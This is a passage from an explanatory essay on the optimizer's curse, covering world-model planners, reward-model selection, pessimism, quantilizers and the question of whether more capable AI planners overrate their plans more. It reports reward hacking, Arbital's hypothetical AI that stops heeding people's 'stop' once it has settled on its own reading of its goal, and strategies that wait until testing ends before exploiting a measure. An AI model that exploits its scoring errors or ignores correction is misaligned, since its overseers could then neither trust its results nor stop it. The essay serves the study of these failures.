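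With 9,000 candidates the bound is 8.5σ, and with four times as many it is 9.2σ, so the size of the errors matters far more than the number of candidates. If σ is small compared with the gap between good plans and bad ones, the planner will choose a good candidate whenever it has one, so a failure means it had none. If σ is large, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will usually be the one whose cost the model underestimates most.

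On Metaworld the prediction errors were large. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost formula to the states that the plans reached, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but when they applied it to the predicted states, the AUROC was 0.54. The goal and the formula were sound, but the predictions were poor. In all 68 cases where the planner's lowest-cost candidate failed, the true cost was higher than the predicted one, typically by a factor of 2.3. The known solutions had a true cost of 0 but a predicted cost of 0.58, while the candidates that the planner chose had a predicted cost of 0.32.

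Within a single task, the predicted cost ranked only 25% of the pairs of successful and failed plans correctly, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because a search had selected many of the failed plans for their low predicted cost.

If the diagnosis is right, a larger search should help with search failures but not scoring failures. Jia and colleagues gave CEM four times as many sequences per round and tested whether tasks with a larger drop in predicted cost also had a larger drop in true cost. Before the test, they predicted a rank correlation above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Metaworld.

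| Task and model | Correlation | Solved, normal search | Solved, larger search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

All four predictions held. On Metaworld the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks with either model, and this had no relation to the true cost. But the contrast between PushT and Metaworld is clear only for DINO-WM. With JEPA-WM, the correlations are too close to rule out chance, and the larger search solved seven more tasks on Metaworld and only two more on PushT. (The gain of seven could also be luck.)

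Offering the planner good candidates is a cleaner test. For each task, Jia and colleagues found up to 100 demonstrated action sequences with similar starts and ends, and added them to the planner's final candidates. On PushT, this raised the number of tasks solved from 62 to 78 of 96 with DINO-WM, and from 68 to 82 with JEPA-WM. The planner still solved every task it had solved before. On Metaworld, it chose a demonstrated sequence in only one task with DINO-WM and in none with JEPA-WM.

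In another test on 168 new Metaworld tasks, the planner had to choose among 30 demonstrated sequences. It solved 84 tasks with one model and 87 with the other. Executing the average of the same 30 sequences, without a model, solved 127. Averaging needs good demonstrations and the robot hand's goal position, and it solved 13 tasks when Jia and colleagues left out the goal position.

The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues rounded the numbers inside the DINO-WM model for PushT to 6 bits, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% to 80%. JEPA-WM showed no such rise until 4 bits, when its share reached 73%. Doubling the distance to the goal had a similar effect on DINO-WM, where 13 of 25 failures were scoring failures, but 18 of JEPA-WM's 19 failures were still search failures.

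The two groups' results agree on PushT, where Tian and colleagues found that planners lose few or none of the problems they solve. On Wall, Jia and colleagues attribute most DINO-WM failures to search, while Tian and colleagues found that the search drops good plans because bad ones score better. Both can be true of the same problem, because a perfect path through the door can score better than anything the planner samples while the planner's own bad plans score better than its good ones. As Jia and colleagues point out, labeling a failure as a search failure means only that the model scores one particular solution better than the planner's. The planners also differed in how many sequences they kept per round, 30 for Tian and colleagues and 10 for Jia and colleagues.

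### An experiment where more search made little difference

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no sign that a stronger optimizer makes a planner more overoptimistic. A simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without touching hazards. Younger compared CEM and MPPI with a method that repeatedly replaces the world model with a linear approximation around the current plan and solves the simpler problem exactly. This method could start from its own previous plan or from one found by a small MPPI search.

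For each plan that a planner carried out, Younger compared the predicted reward with the reward the robot then received. Every planner's predictions were too high, by an average that ranged across the planners from 2.05 to 2.19 for plans of 10 steps, from 2.20 to 2.44 for 20 steps, and from 2.41 to 2.56 for 30 steps.

Much of this overstatement probably did not come from selection. To estimate the reward beyond the end of a plan, Younger trained a network to predict better-than-average outcomes, so that the planner could improve on the behavior in its training data. This adds optimism to every plan, not just the one the planner picks. The robot also had only two controls, so a search had few directions in which to go wrong. Similarly, Boney and colleagues' planners did not find errors to exploit when balancing a pole on a cart, which needs little control, but did when steering a simulated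 running animal with more joints.

Extra search also helped little. Younger gave CEM and MPPI 128 times the original 512 sequences per round. On the easier of the two tasks, MPPI's average reward rose from 0.87 to 1.15, but CEM's fell from 0.98 to 0.94 and the share of CEM runs that hit hazards rose from 18% to 26%. On the harder task, both planners earned slightly more reward and hit hazards about as often. These results fit the six combinations in which Tian and colleagues' planners lost few problems, and suggest that the harm from searching longer varies a great deal between settings. They don't show whether overstatement rises during a single search, because Younger compared finished planners, not successive rounds.

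### Using the world model as a critic

A world model can be good at comparing plans from other sources but useless for comparing plans that a search has optimized against it. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. At each of 300 moments in the task, they took eight candidate plans from each of three sources, carried out every plan from the same starting state, and compared the predicted with the true distance to the target. The sources were a long gradient search inside the model, recorded actions from similar situations, and a network that had learned from recordings to suggest actions for a given goal.

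| Source of the plans | Rank correlation, predicted and true error | How often the model picked the best of eight | True error of the model's pick | Average overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Suggestions from the network | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time, so the model's scores were no better than chance at identifying the best plan from the gradient search. The model ranked the other plans usefully, though far from perfectly. Its rankings were most accurate for the recorded actions, but those gave the worst results because nobody had chosen them with the goal in mind.

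Liu and colleagues also tracked the gradient search as it ran. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90, by which point the overstatement had grown from 8.6 to 16.7. Their planner therefore lets the network suggest plans and uses the model mostly to choose among them. Across three separately trained models, choosing among up to 200 suggestions at each level of planning solved 78.7% of the maze tasks, compared with 67.6% for the long gradient search, and used about one-eightieth of the computation. Following a single suggestion without the model solved only 44.7%. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original suggestion, raised success to 89.1% even with fewer suggestions.

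Starting near recorded behavior helped in other experiments too. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) shows a PushT search in which CEM found a plan with a lower predicted cost than the demonstrator's (4.40 against 4.75), but its largest action was 2.3 times the demonstrator's. The paper's planner starts from a learned suggestion, improves it with a short gradient search, and adds a second score that estimates the final positions of objects. Over four tasks with 50 trials each, CEM solved 77% of problems. The new planner solved 91% without the second score and 96.5% with it, so most of the gain came from the starting point and the method of search. Doubling the length of the gradient search lowered success to 91%, though with so few trials that drop is only suggestive.

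In *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a planner takes over only when a robot seems to be failing. An existing controller normally runs the robot arm, and a learned monitor estimates whether the arm is still making progress. When the estimate drops, the planner uses CEM to search the world model for a short correction close to the controller's output, and the controller then resumes. In 3,000 simulated trials, this raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. On a real robot opening a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials).

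Crosby and colleagues ran the simulated trials in pairs with identical starting conditions, so they could count both the failures the planner prevented and those it caused. The planner rescued 369 runs that would have failed and ruined 102 that would have succeeded. The monitor had interrupted about 16% of the runs that would have succeeded, or roughly 350, so nearly three in ten of those interruptions ended in failure. The monitor's false alarms were partly to blame, but Crosby and colleagues also found that the planner can choose actions that score well only because the model is wrong. On the one task where overall success fell, the model sometimes predicted that the gripper had grasped a thin wine bottle when it hadn't, and the robot knocked the bottle over.

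## Testing plans against reality, and choosing more cautiously

Besides applying shrinkage to the evidence it already has, a planner can collect new evidence about the plan it has chosen. Suppose a company picks the best-looking of 1,000 plans and then commissions a second, independent study of that plan alone. The luck that put the plan on top in the first study has no effect on the second. If the second study's error averages zero, the company can use that study's result as its forecast without correcting it, so it doesn't need a prior, the size of the error or a count of the plans it compared. Double Q-learning uses the same principle inside a learning program.

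Testing the winning plan on held-out data corrects the forecast but doesn't improve the choice, which the company has already made. If the company can't collect more data and has to set aside half of what it has for the test, the typical error in the estimates it uses to choose grows by a factor of about 1.4. With τ = σ = 1 and 1,000 plans, the realized value of the chosen plan then falls from 2.29 to 1.87. A small test is also imprecise. In Hu and Tang, a test on 64 unseen questions removed the bias but left a typical error nearly as large as the average gain.

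### How reuse erodes a test

If the company dislikes the test result, changes the plan, runs the same test again and keeps the better version, the test becomes part of the selection. When the company tries ten equally good versions, the best test score is too high by an average of 1.54 times the test's standard error, as in any other choice among ten.

Reuse can do more damage than that when each attempt builds on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, so nobody can average more than 50% on new questions. An analyst writes 500 random answer sheets and scores each one. The best sheet gets about 55%. If the analyst instead reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and lets all 500 sheets vote on each question, the majority answers get about 71% of the test right, because the vote combines the little information that each score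 gives about the answers. The same method still averages only 50% on new questions.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues studied this problem, known as adaptive data analysis, and in 2015 proposed a test set that analysts can reuse. Their procedure compares a candidate's score on the selection data with its score on the held-out data. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out score with random noise added. Otherwise, the analyst sees only the selection score. The analyst therefore learns about the held-out data only when the selection score was misleading. However, the answers are less precise, and the procedure can report only a limited number of discrepancies before the test set is no longer reliable.

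### Calculating the bias

For some decisions, a planner can calculate the average overstatement and subtract it without held-out data. Suppose a shop sets one stock level, and its daily cost is the squared difference between that level and the day's demand. Demand has a variance of 100, and the shop has records for ten days. The level with the lowest cost over those days is their average demand. On average, this level costs 90 a day on the recorded days but 110 a day on new ones, because the shop chose it to fit the recorded days.

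The gap is twice the variance divided by the number of days. The shop can estimate the variance from its records and add the correction. The table compares this correction with methods that split the data.

| Method | Average forecast of daily cost | Average true cost | Extra problems to solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost on the same ten days | 90 | 110 | 0 |
| Choose on five days, test on the other five | 120 | 120 | 0 |
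| Five-fold cross-validation | 112.5 | 110 | 5 |
| Leave one day out at a time | 111.1 | 110 | 10 |
| Calculated correction | 108 | 110 | 0 |

Cross-validation repeatedly sets aside part of the data, chooses a plan using the rest, and tests that plan on the part set aside. Its forecasts are slightly pessimistic because each trial choice uses fewer days of data than the final one. The calculated correction is slightly too small here because the variance in the records underestimates the true variance, but this remaining error shrinks quickly as the records grow.

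*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) extends such corrections to a wide range of decisions. Its method generalizes the Akaike information criterion, which statisticians use to compare how well models fit, so that it can also compare how well decisions perform. In one example, an investor has 100 observations of 40 assets and must choose how strongly to guard against errors in the data. The uncorrected estimate overstates how well every setting performs, and five-fold cross-validation understates it. The corrected estimates are close enough to the truth to identify the best setting.

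The calculation requires formulas for the cost and for how the decision depends on the data. It also relies on small changes in the data having small effects on the decision, which isn't the case for a search that jumps between unrelated plans. The correction covers only chance variation in the sample, so it can't help if future days are unlike the recorded ones.

### Ranking plans by a lower bound

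Pessimism, in this technical sense, means ranking each plan by a cautious figure instead of its estimate:

score = V − λ · u

Here V is the estimate, u is the planner's figure for the typical size of its error, and λ sets the degree of caution. The rule can change the ranking only if u differs between plans, but the effect can then be large. In Yudkowsky's example of ten options, λ = 1 cuts the chance of choosing a bad one from 90% to about 40%, and λ = 2 cuts it to about 5%. Unlike shrinkage, the rule needs no prior.

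Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, explain why a planner should fear overestimates more than underestimates. Let b be the best plan and c the plan with the highest estimate. Since V_c is at least V_b,

μ_b − μ_c ≤ (μ_b − V_b) + (V_c − μ_c)

The first bracket is the amount by which the planner underestimated the best plan. The second is the amount by which it overestimated the chosen plan, which could be the largest overestimate among all the plans. A guarantee therefore requires a decent estimate for one good plan and no large overestimate for any plan.

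Pessimistic selection can keep the loss from a wrong choice small even when only the best plan's estimate is accurate. It subtracts a penalty from each plan's estimate and chooses the plan with the highest resulting score. If each penalty is at least as large as the error in that plan's estimate, no plan's score exceeds its true value, and the loss is at most 2u_b, where u_b is the penalty for the best plan. For example, suppose the best plan's estimate is accurate to within 1 and some others only to within 100. Choosing by the estimates could lose as much as 101, while choosing by the scores, with penalties equal to those margins, would lose at most 2.

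This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent has to learn from a fixed record of past actions and can't try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtract a penalty at every step as the agent works backward from the end of the task. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update as

Q(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

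where the penalty Γ is large for actions that are rare in the record. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n for an action tried n times. An action that averaged 0.6 over 100 tries scores 0.5, while an action that paid 1 on its only try scores 0. Because the penalty applies at each step, lucky results don't build up along a chain of actions.

Jin and colleagues prove that with a suitable penalty, the loss depends only on how well the record covers the best course of action, and not on lucky results from irrelevant actions. For problems with a certain linear structure, they also prove that no method can guarantee a much better result from the same data.

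However, a pessimistic planner passes over good plans that it knows little about. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. The record covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays the first machine for all 100 turns, even if the second pays out 90% of the time. Their agent has no penalty and considers many possible models of the second machine. It tries that machine briefly and then stays with whichever is better, so it loses a little if the second machine is worse and gains a lot if the second is better.

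On 33 standard datasets of simulated control tasks, the method roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behavior was poor. Because it doesn't penalize uncertainty, it limits overestimates by simulating further ahead. A planner usually simulates some steps and then adds an estimate of the value of everything that follows, and much of the overestimation comes from that estimate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final estimate counts for 95% of its value after five steps but for less than 1% after 512. The method stops a simulation early when its models' predictions differ too much, so it still uses uncertainty, but to limit how far it predicts instead of to lower the estimated value.

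Cautious methods can also fail when the recorded data lack variety. Crosby and colleagues used recordings of their robot controller to train replacements with two standard offline methods. On four tasks, the original controller succeeded 65.2% of the time and the replacements 39.6% and 42.2%. The original nearly always acted the same way in the same situation, so the recordings contained little information about better actions.

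### Pessimism for language models

The round-trip check for robot plans is the same kind of penalty, and language models can use one too. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small model write up to 512 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. They also trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal signals on ordinary answers. This network predicts badly on unusual answers, and its prediction error serves as u. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

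| Questions | Reward score, best number of answers | Reward score, 512 answers | Score minus penalty, 512 answers | Penalty alone, 512 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school math | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Competition math | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With 512 answers, the penalty improved the choice on all three sets. The network had trained only on grade-school math, so the gains on the other two sets suggest that its ability to detect unusual answers generalizes fairly well. But on the harder questions, picking the most ordinary answer worked better than also taking the reward model's scores into account, which means that the scores made the choice worse.

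Some of the benefit probably comes from formatting. In one case, the wrong answer that the penalty moved from first to 996th among 1,000 was long-winded and lacked the required final line. A penalty on unusual answers also can't distinguish a strange mistake from a strange but brilliant solution. Arbital warns that an AI with a penalty large enough to catch every error might never act, and that its programmers might then switch off the penalty in cases that look safe.

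### Searching less hard

Generating fewer answers gets much of the same benefit. On grade-school math, the reward model alone reached 79.3% with the best number of answers, compared with 81.1% for the penalty with 512. The difficulty is finding the best number. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a method for this, HedgeTune, in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They show that as the number of answers increases, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or turns once, so a planner can search for the peak. They state this for any measure of true quality, but it needs a condition, such as quality that rises and then falls as the reward score increases. Otherwise there can be several peaks. Finding the peak requires measuring true quality, so HedgeTune still needs testing, only at an earlier stage.

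In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a different limit, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, and ranks them by estimated value. Then it picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

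The quantilizer limits the harm that the estimates leave out, whatever the shape of the errors. It can't pick any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its expected harm of this kind is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% of actions and 100 times for the top 1% (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). If an ordinary action leads to disaster one time in 10,000, an action from the top 1% does so at most one time in 100. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit on this harm reaches a higher estimated value.

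Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions and then picking the highest-scoring one gives no such guarantee, as the essay *when to use quantilization* points out. That rule still picks a single action, and all the hidden harm could come from that action.

The table shows what the guarantee is worth for 10,000 plans when true values and ordinary errors both have a typical size of 1. The last column uses the earlier example in which one estimate in a thousand is a blunder with an error of about 100.

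| How the planner chooses | Realized value, ordinary errors only | Realized value, with blunders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest estimate | 2.72 | 0.04 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.24 | 1.24 |

If the errors are ordinary, choosing at random from the top 1% gives up about 30% of the value. If blunders exist, it keeps nearly all the value that a maximizer would lose, because only about five of the top 100 plans are blunders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, rejects quantilizers as not cost-effective because they restrict an agent's planning everywhere. That judgment fits the case of ordinary errors (middle column), but it fits the case with blunders (last column) only if the planner has some other way to recognize them.

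The guarantee is weaker over many decisions. A 1% risk of disaster, repeated independently 100 times, gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions often have extremely good or bad results. Demski and Garrabrant compare the method to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, and ask how anyone would estimate the share of rotten apples or decide how much risk to accept.

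In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car earned reward for moving right, so an agent trained to maximize reward parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. The quantilizers, which learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximizing agent on all three tasks but did somewhat worse than imitation of all the demonstrations on two. The theoretical guarantee for quantilizers requires that the hidden part of the reward can't be large and positive, so it applied to only one task, a pinball game, which was one of the two where imitation did better. Carey also proves that if the hidden part can be arbitrarily large in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

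### Carrying out a plan in stages

A planner that acts in stages can replace part of its forecast with results. The earlier ten-step plan, with five equally good actions at each step, looks 11.6σ better than it is. If each action really loses 0.5σ, the planner expects a total gain of about 6.6σ, but the plan actually loses 5σ. If the planner commits to all ten steps at the start, it takes the full loss. If it checks after each step, it sees a loss of about 0.5σ after the first step, where it had forecast a gain of about 0.7σ, and it can stop.

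Replanning alone doesn't fix the forecasts. Each new plan is again chosen because it looks best, so the remaining steps look as good as before. A planner that treats each shortfall as bad luck will carry on to the end. The planner must use the results to update its estimates as well as its position.

Carrying out a plan in stages takes extra time and interrupts the work. When Crosby and colleagues let a planner correct a real robot as it worked, the robot made 20% fewer movements within its 30-second limit, although it still succeeded more often. Replanning more often doesn't always help. In their simulations, the success rate was about the same when the planner replanned after two actions (81.0%) as when it replanned after five (82.3%).

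### More candidates or better estimates

A planner with extra computing power or money can compare more plans or estimate the same plans more accurately. The bell-curve formulas show which helps more. The table starts from 1,000 plans whose true values have a spread of 1, and covers errors of 1 and 3.

| Change | Realized value (σ = 1) | Overstatement (σ = 1) | Realized value (σ = 3) | Overstatement (σ = 3) |
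| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 4 times as many plans | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 times as many plans | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Errors half as large | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

With σ = 1, a thousandfold larger search raises the expected true value of the chosen plan to 3.44, compared with 2.90 from halving the errors. With σ = 3, halving the errors is better, at 1.80 to 1.54. The two are equal when σ is about 1.7τ. This comparison favors search because it ignores how much data each option needs. If errors come from limited data, halving them takes four times the data, about as much as estimating four times as many plans. For the same amount of data, better estimates lead to a better choice whenever σ is more than about 0.6τ. They also reduce the overstatement of the chosen plan's value, which a larger search increases.

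The planner can do better still by spending its extra effort unevenly. Suppose σ = 1 and it tests only the ten plans with the highest estimates, each with a new error of 0.5. It then combines each test with the original estimate and picks the best. The chosen plan is worth about 2.8 on average. Halving the errors of all 1,000 estimates gives 2.9 but takes 75 times as much new data. Even perfect tests of the ten finalists would raise the value only to about 3.0. (The winner's test score is again too high, because ten plans competed for it, so the forecast still needs shrinkage or a further test.)

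These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the planner's model contains a flaw, running the same model for longer doesn't halve the error from that flaw, and a test against reality is worth much more than the table shows.

### Where testing runs out

Some plans can't be tried out first. A company can test a product in one city and withdraw it, but it can't merge with a rival for a month as a trial. When a step can't be undone, planners have to test a substitute, such as a simulation or a scale model, and the forecast's accuracy then depends on how closely the substitute resembles the real thing. Rare disasters make testing harder. If 300 trials pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials.

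Opponents may behave differently once the test is over. A competitor might ignore a product sold in one city and cut its prices when the product goes nationwide. Demski and Garrabrant note that anyone who wants to exploit a measure has a reason to wait until testing ends. They add that harmful strategies can come from a system's own search, and that these won't appear until the search is powerful enough to find them. Passing a test with a weak search is therefore poor evidence that the system would pass with a stronger one.

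Test conditions may also differ from the conditions in which a planner will act. The controller that Crosby and colleagues used succeeds 98.0% of the time on its standard benchmark. When they varied the starting positions of the robot arm and the objects enough to cause failures, its success rate fell to 72.6%. On four of the tasks, increasing the variation in the arm's position by another half lowered the rate from 65.2% to 44.5%. More trials on the standard benchmark would have made the 98.0% figure more precise without revealing these drops.

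## Whether a more capable AI planner would be more disappointed

A more capable AI planner could compare more plans and consider stranger ones, far from anything its model has learned about. Both changes increase how much it overestimates the value of the plan it chooses. It could also make smaller errors, judge better how large they are, and test more plans before committing to one, all of which reduce the overestimate. Whether it would be more disappointed than a weaker planner depends on which of these abilities grow fastest.

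### What a wider search does to the odds of success

Many plans either succeed or fail, so the planner estimates each plan's probability of success. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, which makes them awkward to use in formulas that assume a bell curve. Log-odds have no such limits. A plan's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of success to its chance of failure, so 0 means a 50% chance of success, 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

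Suppose the candidate plans have true log-odds with a mean of −2 and a spread of 1, and the estimates have a typical error of 1. The bell-curve formulas then give the average estimate and the average true value of the best-looking plan, and the table shows both as probabilities.

| Plans compared | How likely the chosen plan looks to succeed | How often it succeeds | Real chance of failure, as a multiple of the forecast |
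| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 54% | 31% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 57% | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 79% | 28 |

The wider search finds much better plans. The disappointment rises from 23 to 36 percentage points, then falls to 20 because no plan can look more than 100% likely to succeed. But the planner underestimates its risk of failure by a steadily larger factor. With a million plans to choose from, it expects to fail about once in 130 attempts and fails about once in five.

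These figures hold the size of the errors fixed, which is unrealistic for a planner that is getting more capable. The next table keeps the search at a million plans and changes the errors.

| Typical error | How likely the chosen plan looks to succeed | How often it succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99.99% | 54% |
| 1 | 99% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 90% |

The effect of search grows so slowly that a modest gain in accuracy can cancel it. If the errors shrink by about a quarter, the planner can go from 1,000 plans to a million without increasing the overstatement in log-odds. If they halve, it can go from ten plans to a million. But if the wider search reaches plans for which the errors are twice as large, the planner succeeds slightly less often than it did with 1,000 plans and the smaller errors (54% against 57%), while predicting almost certain success.

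### Why exposure might grow

Yudkowsky claims in Arbital that the optimizer's curse gets worse as an AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful AI searches a larger space and can find smaller flaws in its estimates. The claim also covers an AI that never lists its options, because a search that improves one plan in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimate fastest, still follows the upward errors.

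This argument is weak if a larger search only adds more plans of the same kind, because a small gain in accuracy would offset the effect. It is stronger if the larger search reaches plans whose value is harder to estimate. Suppose the planner compares 1,000 familiar plans with errors of 1, as before, and then becomes able to think of 1,000 unfamiliar ones that are just as good on average but whose estimates have errors of 3. The highest estimate now almost always belongs to an unfamiliar plan. That plan looks 99.97% likely to succeed, but the real success rate falls from 57% to 30%.

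Shrinkage would solve this if the planner knew which estimates were noisy. The planner would then pick a familiar plan and again succeed about 57% of the time. But planners usually learn how noisy their estimates are from the record of similar plans, and an unprecedented plan has no such record. For example, a government that wants to redesign its currency around a new technology has no earlier attempts to compare with their forecasts.

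A planner's success can also make its records out of date. Maier and colleagues discuss *performativity*, in which a system changes the environment it learned from. Their example is a recommendation system whose suggestions alter what its users do. This effect grows with a system's power to change its surroundings, so a very capable planner might be worst at predicting the consequences of its most ambitious plans.

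Testing may not keep up either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, for instance by finding out what stands in the way of simulated trials. Until these bottlenecks are removed, they limit the overall speedup. If real-world trials take up a fifth of a project's time, making everything else a hundred times faster speeds up the whole project less than fivefold. The planner would then compare far more plans for each one it tests.

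### Better knowledge removes some of the error

The main reply is that capability also makes predictions more accurate, and Yudkowsky accepts this. As an AI learns more, it stops overrating plans because of mistaken facts. Arbital names four situations in which a planner can search a large space safely:

- It has a good prior and knows how large its errors are.
- Its estimates are very precise.
- The plans share most of their error.
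- The best plans are ahead by more than the uncertainty in the estimates.

More capability could bring about the first two, while the other two depend largely on the problem.

The world-model experiments support this reply, with a qualification. After Tian and colleagues corrected the faulty positions in one model's training data, its planner lost few of the problems it had solved. But ordinary accuracy tests had missed the flaw, and more data of the same kind would have made the model more precise without fixing it.

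Some proposals have an AI stay cautious wherever it is unsure what people want, but Arbital describes how the AI could lose that caution as it learns more. In its example, programmers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's objections as evidence about its goal, so it changes its plans when someone warns it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain, works out exactly what the definition implies, and concludes that it should supply everyone with heroin. It no longer responds when people shout "stop", because it has nothing left to learn about the formal goal. The people it serves are badly disappointed even though its forecasts are accurate.

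### A plan only has to work

Another reply is that a planner needs a plan that works more than one that lives up to its forecast. This is right in the log-odds example, where the planner with a million candidates is overoptimistic but succeeds 79% of the time, compared with 31% for the planner with ten.

The reply fails where a wider search selects worse plans, as it did when robot planners optimized for too long against a flawed world model. Travis Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found both outcomes in one set of experiments. Smith had a language model, GLM-4.7, write programs that look for the short DNA patterns to which certain proteins bind. Smith scored the programs on 15 synthetic cases to choose among them, and used 53 real datasets as a held-out test. Smith then collected two pools of independent drafts, written from different prompts, and simulated picking the top-scoring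 draft from increasingly large samples.

In one pool, held-out quality rose with the number of drafts and then leveled off. In the other, it fell because of the blunder problem. One draft had the highest benchmark score but did badly on real data, and larger samples were more likely to include it.

Repeated improvement could do the same damage. In one run, a program's held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as its benchmark score kept rising. The best held-out score in the study, 0.882, came from a run whose benchmark score never exceeded 0.84, although other runs reached 1.0. This is one researcher's work with one model on one problem, but it shows that, for the same task, more search can find better plans in one pool of candidates but not in another.

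### Capable planners need not score everything

A capable planner also doesn't have to score every plan it can imagine and pick the one with the highest score. A person planning a trip compares a few sensible routes, not every possible itinerary. An AI could likewise use its ability to come up with a handful of good candidates, and choosing among so few would select only mildly for plans it overrates.

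The maze experiment with the simulated four-legged robot fits this idea, since choosing among a trained network's suggestions worked better than a long search inside the world model. But following a single suggestion without selection did worse than both.

It is unclear how far this extends to bolder plans. The network suggested good plans because it had learned from recordings of similar behavior, and there are no recordings of unprecedented plans. Developers might instead train a network to suggest whatever scores well. The selection would then happen during training, and the network's suggestions will favor plans that the scores overrate, even before the planner compares them.

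### Goals with exact checks and goals without them

How much this overestimation matters depends on whether the planner can check that a plan works. Suppose the planner in the log-odds example has 1,000 candidates, failed attempts do no harm, and an exact check identifies success. If it can try its five best-looking plans in turn, at least one will work about 97% of the time. If it gets only one attempt, it succeeds 57% of the time. The estimates and their errors are the same in both cases, but when the planner can check and retry, an overrated plan wastes only one attempt.

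Mathematics is the clearest case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). With such a checker, an overrated line of attack can only waste time, so the search can be as wide as its budget allows.

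Few plans in business, government or war have such a check. A company launches a product once, into a market where rivals respond. A general can't try the five best invasion plans and keep the one that works. People may disagree for years about whether a reform succeeded.

Recent measurements suggest that AI systems are improving much faster at tasks that a computer can check. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, and see "a growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the evaluation nonprofit METR found continued exponential progress on some capabilities but weaker results on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff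 considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, needs a clear signal of success. A planner would learn from the same signal where its estimates are wrong.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on a task with no automatic check. They gave the agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

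How the agents responded to bad news is more relevant here than the verdict. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them because of low-quality or synthetic data. Their own automated reviews raised many of the criticisms that the experts later made, but the agents added caveats and continued, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. A planner that acts in stages gains little from seeing results if it responds to them this way.

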